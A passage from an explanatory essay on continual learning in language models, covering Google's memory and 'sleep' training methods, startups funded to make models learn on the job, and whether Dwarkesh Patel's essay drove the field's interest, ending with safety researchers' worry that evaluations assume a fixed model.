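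While awake, the model keeps new information in fast, temporary memory. When it sleeps, it activates spare sets of weights, trains them to reproduce the contents of that memory, and then clears it. Using spare weights keeps the new facts from overwriting old ones. In a second stage, which the researchers call dreaming, the model combines knowledge from different subjects to generate practice examples, discards the poor ones and trains on the rest.

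In one test, the model learned to translate several unfamiliar languages in turn and kept almost all of its ability in the earlier ones, while models trained with standard methods lost theirs. It also learned facts from documents better than models given ordinary further training. But the mathematics tests used a model with only eight billion weights, and people still set the rules for training.

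By December 2026 no laboratory had publicly shown a frontier model that learns a job over six months as Patel's editors do, so in that sense Douglas's prediction had not come true. But he did not define "satisfying", and someone who expects good notes and a long context to be enough could argue that the laboratories were close. Anthropic may also have unpublished results, as some people suspected when its staff began to sound so confident.

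### New companies

Investors funded several remedies. The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns* covers the two most ambitious companies, Flapping Airplanes and Core Automation. UA.News' *Trajectory startup raises $45M in Series A round* and Tech.eu's *kausable raises €12M to rethink how AI learns* (2026) describe two smaller ones. NeoCognition (2026) and RELAI (2026) announced funding too.

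| Company | Funding | What it wants to change |
|---|---|---|
| Flapping Airplanes | $180 million | The basic method of training, so that models need far less data |
| Core Automation | Sought $500 million to $1 billion | The design of models, so that they learn continuously from experience |
| Trajectory | $45 million | The weights of open models, using feedback from a customer's staff |
| NeoCognition | $40 million | Agents, which would build up a picture of the place where they work |
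| kausable | €12 million | Training on cause and effect, so that a model can adapt without new weights |
| RELAI | $6.9 million in total | Whatever part of an agent failed, such as its instructions, tools or notes |

Trajectory wants to keep retraining the weights, while kausable wants to make retraining unnecessary. RELAI uses "continual learning" even for a change to an agent's written instructions. These companies agree on the problem, but using the same term has not led them to the same method. The agent in ResearchGym, by contrast, kept returning to a single method.

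Apart from Core Automation, whose funding was only a target, the companies raised less than $300 million. That is under 2 per cent of the roughly $19 billion that OpenAI was forecast to spend on research compute in 2026.

### Whether the essay caused any of this

Google's work on memory began too early for Patel to have prompted it. Titans came out five months before his essay. A version of Nested Learning appeared at NeurIPS 2025, which stopped accepting submissions in mid-May, more than two weeks before the essay. The researchers could have revised the paper after the deadline, but they had the main idea by then.

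Google's publicity came well after the research. Google explained Titans to a general audience on 4 December 2025, in Behrouz, Razaviyayn and Mirrokni's *Titans + MIRAS* (2025), almost a year after the paper. It presented the sleep method more than a year after an early version had appeared online. Public interest may have encouraged the company to promote existing work. Judging by the announcements alone, a reader would think that Google took up the subject after Patel wrote about it.

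Academic interest also predates the essay. The writer Gwern Branwen's reading list, *'continual learning' directory*, includes many 2024 papers on language models. One of them, by Adam Ibrahim and colleagues, showed that updating a model on new text worked about as well as retraining it from scratch if developers mixed in old text and adjusted the learning rate.

There are some signs that interest grew afterwards. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), a talk at a conference on lifelong learning, mentions increased focus on the area. Turing Post's *Continual Learning Is Back, and It's About to Put Models to Sleep* said in June 2026 that the subject was "back at the center of AI research", after two papers about sleep appeared within about a week. But one of the two, from Google, had been available since the previous September.

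A count of papers for each half-year would be better evidence if it accounted for the growth of the whole field. If papers on continual learning in language models doubled from 100 to 200 while all papers on language models doubled from 5,000 to 10,000, the share would still be 2 per cent. The count would also have to separate new research from old research under a fashionable name. No published count seems to do both.

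Even a real increase could have happened without Patel. During 2025 many more people began to give models long pieces of work, especially in programming, and saw the models forget what they had just learned. Patel wrote the essay because he had seen this himself, and researchers who used the same products could see it for themselves too.

The essay may have influenced the words people used. In January 2025 Hassabis listed long-term memory among the gaps, and by December he was listing continual learning. Researchers had used the term for decades, so he could have picked it up elsewhere. Still, a common name helps people notice that they are discussing the same problem.

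The best evidence about priorities inside a laboratory comes from Jerry Tworek, who left OpenAI to found Core Automation. The Decoder reports that he said fundamental research of this kind was no longer a priority there. He had a reason to say this, because he was raising money for a competitor. But if he was right, more than six months of public discussion had not persuaded OpenAI to give the problem higher priority. Patel also took the laboratories' continued purchases of training exercises as a sign that they did not expect models to learn on the job soon.

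The discussion may have had more effect on investors. Bad news about existing models gives them a reason to fund a new company that promises something different. When announcing NeoCognition's funding, its chief executive, Yu Su, complained that present AI is unreliable and said that people's real strength is learning continuously. None of the companies' announcements credits Patel, and Tech.eu reports that kausable began developing its idea in 2024. Trajectory's founders started later, but they came from Google DeepMind and Apple and would have already known about the problem.

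The public discussion also gave safety researchers time to prepare. The conference talk on continual learning warned that many methods for testing and aligning models assume the model does not change after training. Yejin Choi, a computer scientist, said at Davos in January 2026 that earlier safety tests might no longer be valid for a model that kept learning. When the news site Transformer asked Liu about the consequences of his research, he laughed and said that other people, perhaps politicians, might have to deal with them.
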